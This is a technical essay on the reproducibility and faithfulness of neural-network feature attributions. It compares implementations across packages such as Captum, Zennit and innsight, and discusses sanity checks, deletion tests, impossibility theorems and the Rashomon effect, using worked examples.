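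Poché and colleagues also describe a user debugging a model that recognises emotions. Kernel SHAP highlights plausible tokens, but several predictions are wrong because two data sources number the emotions differently. Scores for the words in a single sentence are unlikely to reveal this kind of fault, since the model can use relevant words to predict a label that has the wrong name.

They report that attributions typically take 10–100 forward passes, which run in seconds. A sentence of 20 words has more than a million on–off combinations, so 100 passes cover about one in 10,000. That may be enough if a single word dominates, as "thrilled" does. If several words have similar scores, their order could easily change with the random seed. Repeating the explanation with a few other seeds would show whether it does, and would take less than a minute.

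## The same method in different software packages

Researchers usually compute explanations with a software package rather than their own code. Each package implements a method with its own code, default settings and conventions for whatever the published formula does not specify. A method has cross-package reproducibility if two implementations give the same scores for the same network, input and stated settings.

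Koenen and Wright compared six packages' scores for the same method on small random networks, and most agreed to within a millionth. But when Peter and colleagues used two packages to compute integrated gradients on a network that analyzes heart recordings, the packages ranked the parts of each recording in very different orders.

### Hooks and copies

The frameworks PyTorch and Keras contain code for an ordinary backward pass, but methods such as DeepLIFT and LRP need a modified one. Some packages modify the ordinary pass with hooks, which are pieces of code that the framework runs whenever it reaches a particular layer. Others build a copy of the network whose layers contain the method's rules.

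| Package | Networks it explains | Approach | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | PyTorch | Hooks | A broad range, with gaps in LRP |
| Zennit | PyTorch | Hooks | Gradient methods and LRP |
| SHAP | PyTorch and Keras | Hooks | Shapley-value methods |
| iNNvestigate | Keras | Copy | Gradient methods and LRP |
| DeepLIFT | Keras | Copy | DeepLIFT |
| innsight | Networks built in R, a language for statistics | Copy | Gradient methods, LRP, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP |

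DeepLIFT's Rescale rule shows how a hook works. For the example network, ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1), at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), an ordinary backward pass uses the ReLU's slope, which is 1. The hook replaces this slope with the multiplier 2/3, and the framework then multiplies by the weights 2 and 1 as usual, giving scores of (1.33, 0.67).

SIGN-XAI2's *Getting started*, the guide to a package that builds on Zennit, warns that Zennit works only on models made entirely of PyTorch modules (the framework's standard building blocks), including their activation functions. If a programmer had written the example network's ReLU as a plain function call, a hook for the Rescale rule would have nothing to attach to. The backward pass would keep the slope of 1 and give (2, 1), with no sign of an error in the scores.

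A package that copies the network needs an equivalent for every layer, even one that only rearranges numbers, which a hook-based package can ignore. innsight accepts models from R's version of PyTorch only if their layers form a simple sequence. If batch normalization comes between a weighted sum and its ReLU, innsight uses the Rescale rule for that ReLU, even when the user has asked for RevealCancel. This substitution would change the example network's scores at (1, −0.5) from (0.75, −0.25) to (0.67, −0.17).

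The approach also affects which methods a package offers. Koenen and Wright explain that hooks suit methods that treat each layer independently of its neighbours, so RevealCancel is hard to implement with them. Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix* accordingly lists only the Rescale rule for its version of DeepSHAP.

Hooks are faster, at least on fully connected networks with many layers. On these networks, innsight took 10–15 times as long as Captum and Zennit, but was faster than the two Keras packages by a similar or larger factor. All six packages explained several large images within a few seconds, so speed is rarely a reason to choose one over another.

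### Random networks with matched settings

Koenen and Wright generated 32 small architectures to check innsight, the package they developed, against the other five. The fully connected architectures take 10 inputs and have 64 hidden units, and the convolutional ones take colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and have five filters. The architectures also differ in their activation function, pooling, number of outputs and whether they have biases. Koenen and Wright gave each architecture 50 random sets of weights, which made 1,600 untrained networks.

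For each network, Koenen and Wright drew 16 random inputs and compared innsight's scores with those of every other package that offered the same method. They averaged the absolute difference between the two packages' scores over the input features. They treated differences of up to 10⁻⁶ as rounding error, because the packages store numbers to only about seven significant digits.

Most results fell within this tolerance. The plain gradient and gradient times input matched in nearly all cases, and so did integrated gradients from Captum and Zennit. LRP scores from these two packages agreed with innsight's far more closely than the tolerance required. Koenen and Wright did not compare Captum and Zennit directly, but if both are within 10⁻⁶ of innsight, they differ from each other by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶.

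This agreement depended on matching the packages' settings. Captum and iNNvestigate always use LRP's simple rule for average pooling layers, so Koenen and Wright configured innsight to do the same. They list Captum as using a right-hand sum for integrated gradients, which isn't its default, so they presumably changed that setting too. With default settings, the packages may agree less closely.

Even with matched settings, some results differed. For integrated gradients, the only different results came from the DeepLIFT package, which uses a midpoint sum instead of a right-hand one. With the 20 steps that Koenen and Wright used, the DeepLIFT package would give (1.3, 0.65) for the example network, and innsight would give (1.4, 0.7).

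DeepSHAP scores from the SHAP package differed mainly on networks with max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. Suppose a pooling layer covers two cells that contain 4 and 0 at the baseline and 3 and 5 at the input. The maximum rises from 4 to 5 and moves from the first cell to the second. Each package has to divide this rise of 1 between the first cell, which fell by 1, and the second, which rose by 5. To do this, the SHAP package uses the larger of the two maxima, here 5, while innsight and Captum use each maximum separately.

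The clearest disagreement concerned LRP's alpha-beta rule in iNNvestigate, and it appeared only in networks with biases. Koenen and Wright reduced it to a network with one input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, whose output is 0.75. With α = 1 and β = 0, only the input's positive contribution counts, so the input should receive the full 0.75, as it does in innsight. iNNvestigate gives it 1, more than the whole output. With α = 2 and β = −1, innsight gives 1.5 and iNNvestigate gives 2.

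Koenen and Wright think that iNNvestigate probably counts the bias among the positive contributions even when it is negative. The positive total is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 instead of 1, and the input's share is 1/0.75 of the relevance. On the example network at (1, 1), the same convention would change the scores for α = 1 from (1.33, 0.67) to (2, 1). The simple rule gives the same scores, so a user who chose the alpha-beta rule to avoid the simple rule's problems would still have them.

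The remaining large differences came from networks that use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) as their activation function. Tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1 and is almost flat for large inputs. The Rescale rule divides a change in activation by a change in the weighted sum, and both can be tiny. Near 1, rounding can shift the difference between two stored activations by about 0.00000006. If the weighted sums differ by only 0.0001, the multiplier is then off by about 0.0006. The largest error that Koenen and Wright found for the Rescale rule was about 0.001. Packages also handle denominators close to zero differently, which probably explains some of the smaller discrepancies.

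Calculating with more digits would reduce the tanh errors but not the differences in the summation rule, max pooling or bias, where the packages compute different formulas. Random networks are well suited to finding such differences, because they exercise all of the code and nobody expects the heat map to show anything in particular. They are less useful for judging how much the differences matter in a large trained network.

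### Heart recordings

Peter and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right side of the heart. The network takes an electrocardiogram with 12 leads, each recording the heart's activity from a different position. It classified 96.98% of the test recordings correctly.

They explained its predictions with integrated gradients in TSInterpret, which runs Captum's code, and in SIGN-XAI-2, which runs Zennit's. Both used an all-zero baseline and 50 steps. Over 443 recordings, the mean rank correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.14, and it did not exceed 0.5 for any recording. (Peter and colleagues call these the whole test set, but they also describe the test set as 10% of 3,316 recordings, which would be about 332.)

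Among the 5% of points that each package scored highest, the overlap (shared points divided by distinct points) was 0.26. So about 41% of each package's top points were also among the other's, compared with 5% by chance. The packages' results partly agreed on the most important points but disagreed on the order of the rest, which is a clue to why the scores differ.

In the recording that Peter and colleagues show, only SIGN-XAI-2 highlighted the M-shaped wave that cardiologists use to recognise the condition. This makes its explanation more plausible, but the network may have relied on another part of the signal. Three of the five researchers also worked on SIGN-XAI-2 or the method behind it, so an independent group should repeat the comparison, though their involvement is no reason to doubt the measurements.

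### What could have caused the mismatch

Captum 0.6.0 and Zennit 0.5.0 gave the same integrated gradients in tests by Koenen and Wright. The difference therefore most likely comes from something that TSInterpret or SIGN-XAI-2 adds, or from a setting other than the baseline and the number of steps. A fault in a later release of Captum or Zennit is also possible. Nobody has published a confirmed explanation, but the documentation and code suggest several possible causes.

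The summation rule is a poor one. Captum's default is the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces its points unevenly and weights them differently, whereas Zennit uses a right-hand sum. With a zero baseline and each package's default number of steps, the example network at (1, 1) gets these scores:

| Package | Default steps | Summation rule | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 50 | Gauss–Legendre | (1.31, 0.65) |
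| innsight | 50 | Right-hand | (1.36, 0.68) |
| Zennit | 20 | Right-hand | (1.40, 0.70) |
| Exact integral | – | – | (1.33, 0.67) |

The step count for Captum comes from its code, and those for innsight's *IntegratedGradient* and Zennit come from their documentation. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* describes another convention, the trapezoidal rule. The gaps could be wider in a deep network, but with 50 steps they are very unlikely to produce a negative correlation on average.

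TSInterpret can apply Temporal Saliency Rescaling, which masks time points and features separately and multiplies the resulting scores. *TSR*, a documentation page from FZI, the research centre that develops TSInterpret, shows that this rescaling is on by default. The quick-start example on PyPI, the Python package index, also switches it on for integrated gradients. A user who selects integrated gradients in TSInterpret and leaves the other settings alone therefore gets rescaled scores rather than those of integrated gradients itself.

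A recording with two leads and two time points shows how much the rescaling can change. Suppose the network's output is three times the value of lead 1 at time 1, plus the value of lead 2 at time 2, and all four values are 1. Masking time 1 removes 3 from the total attribution and masking time 2 removes 1. The same goes for leads 1 and 2. Multiplying the score for each lead by the score for each time gives:

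| Point | Integrated gradients | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Lead 1, time 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Lead 1, time 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Lead 2, time 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Lead 2, time 2 | 1 | 1 |

Lead 2 at time 2 drops from second place to last, behind two points that do not affect the network's output. Peter and colleagues describe this procedure elsewhere in their survey, but do not say whether they switched it off for the comparison.

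FZI describes TSInterpret's output, even without the rescaling, as "plain (scaled) weights". Scaling scores to a fixed range leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot lower a rank correlation. Taking absolute values first could lower it, because a strongly negative score would move from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

This possibility fits the published numbers well. Suppose the two packages computed identical scores, but one returned their absolute values. If 57% of the scores were negative, and positive and negative scores had similar sizes, the rank correlation would be −0.14 and the overlap between the top 5% of points would be 0.27, almost exactly what Peter and colleagues measured. This would also explain why the packages shared many of their top points, since the largest positive scores stay at the top in both. It is an inference, however, because the documentation doesn't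 mention absolute values and another cause could produce similar numbers.

Zennit's default could also change the scores. If the user doesn't specify which label to explain, Zennit multiplies the gradient of each output by that output's value and adds the results. Suppose the example network gives the score for "diseased" and a second output, 3·x2, gives the score for "healthy". At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients for "diseased" are (1.33, 0.67). If Zennit applies its default weighting at every step, it gives (1.33, 5.17). The score for x2 is much higher because x2 also contributes to "healthy".

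Zennit also lets the user supply a composite, which assigns an LRP rule to each type of layer. With a composite, its "integrated gradients" average gradients modified by these rules instead of ordinary gradients. PyPI's *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations* gives an example for SIGN-XAI-2 that specifies the label to explain and uses a composite, although for LRP rather than integrated gradients. Researchers who helped to develop SIGN-XAI-2 are unlikely to have overlooked either setting, so TSInterpret's processing seems the more probable source of the mismatch.

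The version of SIGN-XAI-2 could also matter. *SignXAI2*, by Gumpfer, Fischer and Paul, describes version 0.14.0, which supports PyTorch and TensorFlow and includes integrated gradients. For PyTorch, this version uses Zennit with custom hooks. Version 0.15.10 supports only PyTorch, runs Zennit's standard code, and no longer lists integrated gradients among its methods. Peter and colleagues list PyTorch as the only supported framework, which suggests that they used a later version than 0.14.0. Anyone who repeats their test with 0.14.0 may therefore be running different code from theirs.

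Checking whether the scores add up to the total that completeness requires is an easy way to narrow down the cause. In the recording with two leads, the required total is 4, but the rescaled scores add up to 16. In the example with two labels, the required total is 2, but Zennit's default would give 6.5. Captum can return the difference between the actual and required totals along with the scores, but Peter and colleagues do not report this difference for either package. Running Captum and Zennit directly on a few recordings and then adding each package's extra processing one step at a time would show where the scores diverge.

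### The methods that matched

Peter and colleagues found identical scores across packages for the other four methods they compared: the plain gradient, occlusion, feature ablation and deconvolution. Feature ablation replaces features or groups of features with a baseline value, and deconvolution changes how the backward pass treats ReLUs. These results show that the choice of package doesn't always matter, but they may be weaker evidence than they seem.

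Some of these comparisons probably used other packages. TSInterpret's documentation doesn't include deconvolution among its PyTorch methods, and neither Zennit nor the current SIGN-XAI-2 lists feature ablation. Several packages for time series also share code. All five explanation methods in tsCaptum come from Captum, and Quantus takes its 26 explanation methods from Captum, Zennit and a third package. If two packages both call Captum's occlusion, identical scores only show that the same code gives consistent results.

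The scores matched only after Peter and colleagues had chosen matching parameters. This matters for occlusion because Zennit by default hides everything except the window, while ordinary occlusion hides the window itself. With a window that covers one input at a time and zeros for the hidden values, the example network at (1, 1) outputs 1 when only x1 is visible and 0 when only x2 is visible. Zennit's default scores are therefore (1, 0), while ordinary occlusion gives (2, 1). Both methods are reasonable, but Zennit's default measures the output with only one feature visible, while ordinary occlusion measures how much the output drops when that feature is hidden.

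### Methods that still need a comparison

Neither comparison covers LIME or Kernel SHAP, although these are among the best-known data-driven methods. Koenen and Wright also left out SmoothGrad and expected gradients because both rely on random sampling, so two packages would give identical scores only if they used the same random numbers in the same order. Koenen and Wright argue that agreement on the plain gradient also supports these methods, since both are averages of gradients. This is a fair argument about the core calculation, but it doesn't cover settings such as the number of noisy copies SmoothGrad averages. Zennit's default is 20, fewer than the 50 beyond which Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement.

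Packages can also implement what looks like the same sampling method differently. Captum's GradientSHAP builds on expected gradients, and Koenen and Wright count it as an implementation of them. But it also adds random noise to the input, a step that is not in the original formula.

For sampling methods, a fair comparison has to separate differences between packages from variation between seeds. One way is to run each package many times on the same input and compare the agreement within a package to the agreement between packages. If two runs of the same LIME package typically have a rank correlation of 0.94, and runs from two different packages do too, there is no sign that the package matters. A correlation of 0.6 between packages would suggest a real difference. A single run from each package couldn't distinguish these cases.

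LIME's results would probably vary more between packages than those of the gradient methods, because LIME leaves more choices to the programmer. Packages may differ in how they divide the image into segments, what they put in place of a hidden segment, the kernel width, the number of altered copies and how they select features. This prediction is based on how LIME works, not on measurements. The data-driven methods that researchers have compared, occlusion and feature ablation, involve no sampling, and their results matched exactly across packages. It is therefore too early to conclude that either family is more reproducible across packages.

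The comparisons also leave out class activation maps, learned masks and counterfactual searches. Koenen and Wright used no transformers. Peter and colleagues used a single convolutional network, and they acknowledge that their result shows explanations can depend on the package, but not how often this happens.

### What a paper should report

The phrase "we used integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 50 steps" sounds complete. The heart recordings show that it isn't enough, because two groups could follow it exactly and publish different heat maps. To make an explanation reproducible, a paper has to report:

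- The package and its version, together with those of any package underneath. "TSInterpret" alone does not tell the reader which release of Captum did the calculation.
- The network as the package ran it, including the trained weights and any changes to its layers, such as merged batch normalization.
- The output that the scores explain, and whether it is the raw score or the probability.
- The baseline or replacement value, in the units that the network receives after preprocessing.
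- All settings that affect the scores, including defaults. For integrated gradients, these include the summation rule and whether the software multiplies by the input minus the baseline. For LRP, they include the rule for each layer, the size of any stabilizer and the treatment of biases.
- For sampling methods, the number of samples, the seed and how much the scores vary over several seeds. LIME also needs the segments and the kernel width.
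- Any later processing, such as temporal rescaling, absolute values, clipping or enlargement.

Good software can shorten this list. In Zennit, a composite's name identifies a full assignment of LRP rules to layers. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of EpsilonGammaBox, which uses the epsilon rule for fully connected layers, the gamma rule for most convolutional layers, and a special rule for the first convolutional layer that takes into account the lowest and highest possible pixel values. A paper that gives the composite's name, its parameters and the version of Zennit is much easier to reproduce than one that gives only "LRP" as the method.

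Even a complete description can contain mistakes, so researchers should also publish the code that produced the explanations. Koenen and Wright did this and listed the exact software versions. They needed separate environments because the DeepLIFT package ran on Python 3.6 and a 2019 release of TensorFlow, while the other packages used Python 3.8. Old code may stop running as frameworks change, leaving readers with only the written settings.

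Raw scores are useful for the same reason. A published heat map has usually been rescaled and coloured, so a reader can't tell whether a new result matches it to six decimal places or only looks similar. A file of unprocessed scores for a few inputs lets readers check. Researchers could also include the scores for a network small enough to work out by hand. Koenen and Wright exposed the difference in iNNvestigate with only one weight and one bias.

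## Whether the explanations are correct

Two packages that return identical scores have probably implemented the same formula, but the formula may still explain the network poorly. For example, two correct implementations of an edge detector, which marks where an image's brightness changes sharply, would return identical results without using a network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed edge maps beside heat maps from common explanation methods, and some of them looked strikingly similar. Likewise, finding out why two packages disagreed about the heart recordings would not reveal whether the network used the parts of the signal with high scores.

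Nobody knows the correct scores for a large network, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

### Randomizing the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this happens in Inception v3, an image classifier, by replacing its trained weights with random ones. They started at the output and worked back through the network in 17 stages, recomputing the explanatory heat maps after each stage. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

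| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Clear change |
| Grad-CAM | Clear change |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none |

Guided backpropagation, which supplies the finer map in Guided Grad-CAM, computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that both methods had done well on other measures.

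For integrated gradients, the result depends on how one compares the maps. The rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the correlation between their absolute values stayed much higher, and the bird in one photograph remained recognisable after several stages. The outline remains visible because the method multiplies by the input. In an image of a digit on a background of zeros, for example, only the digit can have nonzero scores. Someone who displays absolute values might not notice that the scores came from an untrained network.

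In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit.

All of these methods are model-driven, but occlusion with a black patch can preserve outlines in the same way. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomized all the weights of a small network, and every method it compared passed this randomization test.

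Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can decide the result. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network may depend mostly on the digit's pixels. The maps for the trained and untrained networks could then be similar and both be correct.

To separate the two cases, they designed tasks in which only part of the picture matters. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever object belonged to a fixed group, which included espresso but not baboon. The network's accuracy was about 77%. The gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but highlighted both photographs when applied to an untrained one. Guided backpropagation therefore responds to training in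 some tasks. But this doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph, for which the map may look the same with or without training.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods, because the gradient and guided backpropagation both pass their version. Passing proves little, since a method that returned fresh random noise for every network would also pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the order of randomization. Randomizing from the output down leaves the lower layers trained until late in the test, so a faithful map could keep some of its structure. These criticisms leave the original idea intact. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as checks to run before using a method, not as a judgment of existing ones.

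### Deleting and inserting features

The most common tests of faithfulness remove features in the order of their scores. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the highest-ranked feature, then the next, and records the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so the area under the output curve is small. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the highest-ranked features first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

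For the example network, ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1), at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), there are only two possible rankings:

| Test | Order | Outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | x1, then x2 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Deletion | x2, then x1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Insertion | x1, then x2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Insertion | x2, then x1 | 0, 0, 2 | 0.5 |

Explanations that rank x1 first do better on both tests, and the gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values all rank it first. But the tests use only the order of the scores, so absurd scores of 50 for x1 and −48 for x2 would do just as well.

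Experimenters can also remove the lowest-ranked features first and check how long the prediction stays the same. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, point out that the order of removal matters when features are redundant. In a photograph where either of two dogs is enough for the label "dog", one explanation might rank both dogs above the background, while another ranks one dog first and the other last. If the experimenter removes the top-ranked parts first, the prediction changes after two steps with the first explanation and after three with the second. If the lowest-ranked parts go first, the prediction holds until the last step with both explanations. Removing top-ranked features first therefore favors explanations that find all the evidence, while removing the lowest-ranked first only requires an explanation to find enough evidence to support the prediction.

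Deletion is also open to the same objection as occlusion, because it creates inputs unlike those the network was trained on. Retraining the network on the altered inputs can introduce another error, because the shape of the removed region may reveal the label. If the deleted pixels are exactly those of a dog, the new network can learn to recognise the dog from the outline of the removed region.

Some researchers instead train the network on inputs with missing features. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) converts time series into tokens and replaces 10% or 15% of them with an "unknown" token during training. This prepares the network for some missing tokens, but a deletion test that continues until most tokens are gone still produces inputs with far more missing than those used in training.

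*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions: scores must predict the effects of changes to the input, and the network must have been trained for such changes. For this training, the paper uses masked diffusion, which can mask any share of a text, from none to all of it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues have an interest in the definition because their company, Guide Labs, built the language model Steerling-8B on this principle. The training requirement is sensible, but most existing networks can't meet it without retraining.

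### The same metric in different packages

Infidelity, another common metric, takes the size of the scores into account. It measures how well they predict the effect of a change I to the input:

Infidelity = average of (I · scores − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

The dot multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the products. A lower value is better. The result depends on which changes the experimenter averages over, as the example network at (1, 1) shows:

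| Scores | Removing x1 or x2 | Removing x1, x2 or both |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, (2, 1) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients, (1.33, 0.67) | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Shapley values, (1.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Gradient times input is the best of the three if the inputs are removed one at a time, but the worst if the average also includes removing both together.

Packages for evaluating explanations make different choices here. Le, Nauta and colleagues, in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023), examined 17 packages that contain 86 metrics between them. They chose infidelity for a direct comparison because it had the most implementations. They explained one prediction about a handwritten digit with three methods and computed infidelity with the original code and three packages, all at their default settings:

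| Code | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to different default changes to the input. The methods rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them vary. The gradient's infidelity is 216 times that of integrated gradients in Quantus but only 1.3 times in Captum. Le and colleagues advise comparing values only within one package. This order comes from a single image and three methods, and it can also reverse, as it does in the example network.

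### An impossibility theorem

Some errors come from the explanation method rather than the metric used to evaluate it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, may contain no information about how the output responds to a feature near the input. A method is linear in this sense if, when a network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, so the theorem covers a model-driven method and a data-driven one.

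The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Completeness then fixes the score as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, whatever happens in between. Here are four small ReLU networks with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
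| 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(0.5 − x) | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The first two networks have the same score, although raising x raises the output of one and lowers that of the other. The third has a score of zero but is sensitive to x. The fourth is identical to the first for every x above 0.5, yet its score has the opposite sign. The same problem occurs in networks with many features because, by linearity, each feature in a sum of separate functions gets the score it would get alone.

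The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The possible networks include ones that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", by any rule based on the scores. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right across all networks with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

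specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and training might rarely produce networks like the second one in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered an average case, with functions of the form a·xⁿ − x and a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, a complete score had the wrong sign for the slope in 25–50% of cases. (The range is correct for a baseline that averages zero, a condition missing from the stated result. With other baselines, the share can be close to 1%.)

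The gradient describes the effect of very small changes correctly because it measures the slope directly, but it can't describe the effect of larger ones. The complete scores are still correct as an account of the difference from the baseline, which they give exactly in all four networks. It is a mistake to read them as predictions of what would happen if the feature changed a little.

People do make similar mistakes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem doesn't directly cover on/off criteria, but the inference is still unsafe. If a criterion adds 1 to the output when a second criterion is off and subtracts 1 when the second is on, its Shapley value is zero.

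### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test inputs with each. For every feature they examined, they moved its value up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the true change in output. They then used the scores for two tasks:

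- Recourse, which means advice on how to get a different outcome. The task was to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more, with a high score taken to mean "raise".
- Finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that the network should ignore. The task was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, with a large positive or negative score taken to mean "yes".

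SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, although each failed in many cases. On the images, all five methods were close to guessing.

Neither family did consistently better. The more successful group contained two model-driven methods and one data-driven method, and the less successful group contained one of each. The more successful methods all estimate slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues ran LIME on small random changes to the feature values instead of switching features off, so its coefficients were slopes too. Both tasks concern small changes, which suits these methods.

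The recourse task also put SHAP and integrated gradients at an unnecessary disadvantage. For example, in the linear network 2·x with a baseline of 0, the score at x = −1 is −2, so following the rule would mean lowering x, even though raising x raises the output. The rule doesn't account for x being below the baseline. Dividing the score by x minus the baseline would correct this error.

Bilodeau and colleagues used two baselines for integrated gradients. One was the average of the data, and many feature values lie below it. The other, the minimum of each feature, avoids this problem and generally did better, but the results were still often close to guessing. The poor results on recourse therefore come partly from the rule for reading the scores. The theorem still holds because it covers every possible rule.

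The image results are weak evidence about how people use heat maps, because Bilodeau and colleagues sampled ten pixels and changed each one separately, whereas a person usually looks at whole regions. A method could be useless for predicting the effect of changing one pixel and still highlight the region that contains an object, such as a dog.

### When methods disagree

Schwenke and Atzmueller note that different methods can give completely different scores for the same network. This doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong. At (0.5, 1.2), the example network's output is 1.2, and the methods disagree about which input matters more:

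| Method | Family | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Model-driven | 2 | 1 |
| LIME with small changes | Data-driven | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | Model-driven | 1 | 1.2 |
| Occlusion | Data-driven | 1 | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients | Model-driven | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Shapley values | Data-driven | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The gradient and LIME rank x1 first because a small increase in x1 raises the output more than the same increase in x2. The other four methods rank x2 first because x2 contributes more to the output relative to the baseline. In this example, methods from different families agree exactly in two cases, and some methods from the same family rank the inputs in opposite orders.

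Hahn and colleagues count agreement between methods as one sign of a good explanation, but two methods can agree because they share an error. Here, gradient times input and occlusion agree perfectly, yet their scores add up to 2.2, nearly twice the output.

A task with a known solution is a better way to settle such disagreements. Schwenke and Atzmueller use artificial data in which logical rules such as "and" and "or" determine the label, and some inputs have no effect on it. In their earlier experiments, many methods gave these irrelevant inputs scores above zero, and no method captured all the necessary information in every scenario. But logical rules are much simpler than photographs, so a method's rank on these tasks may not hold for photographs.

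### Equally accurate networks

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one network. Training again with a different random seed may produce another that is just as accurate but relies on different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes networks that predict different labels for the same input from networks that predict the same label for different reasons. It measures the second form of the effect by how much the networks' highest-scoring features overlap.

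For example, if x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1) is as accurate as the example network. At (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (1.33, 0.67) for the example network and (0.67, 1.33) for the other. Two such networks could make the same decision about a loan applicant, but the explanation could rank income highest for one network and savings highest for the other.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that two features don't have to match perfectly for their ranking to depend on the random seed. If the features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a network swaps their scores and leaves the network's average error unchanged. So if they are positively correlated, even weakly, some seeds can lead to a network that ranks the first feature higher, and others to one that ranks the second higher. This doesn't apply to training procedures that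 always produce the same network or have a built-in preference for certain features. The proof doesn't show how often training produces each ranking.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) treats such contradictions as a reason to question whether explanations are faithful. In the example, though, both explanations are accurate, because the two networks use the inputs differently. The difference would show in their outputs if x1 and x2 stopped matching. At (1, 0), the example network outputs 1 and the other outputs 0.

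*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found policies, which are models that choose a series of actions, that behaved identically in their original environment but had different attributions. Their behaviour diverged when conditions changed, so the attributions had reflected a real difference that accuracy alone could not reveal.

The contradiction does rule out treating one network's scores as facts about the world. If a network that predicts disease gives a high score to one of two correlated blood tests, an equally accurate network might give the high score to the other, so the score is weak evidence that the first test matters medically. Madsen and colleagues argue that equally accurate models can contradict each other, and propose limiting the problem by giving every training run the same concepts and the same representation of a missing input. A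 shared baseline isn't enough, however, because both networks in the earlier example use (0, 0) and their scores are still opposite.

### Checking an explanation from outside

The people affected by a decision usually see only the decision and its explanation, and the company that provides both may have a reason to mislead them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether many such people could check the explanations by pooling what they received. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that should match the network within some region around the input. Someone auditing the pooled data can check each rule only against the decisions of other people whose inputs fall inside its region.

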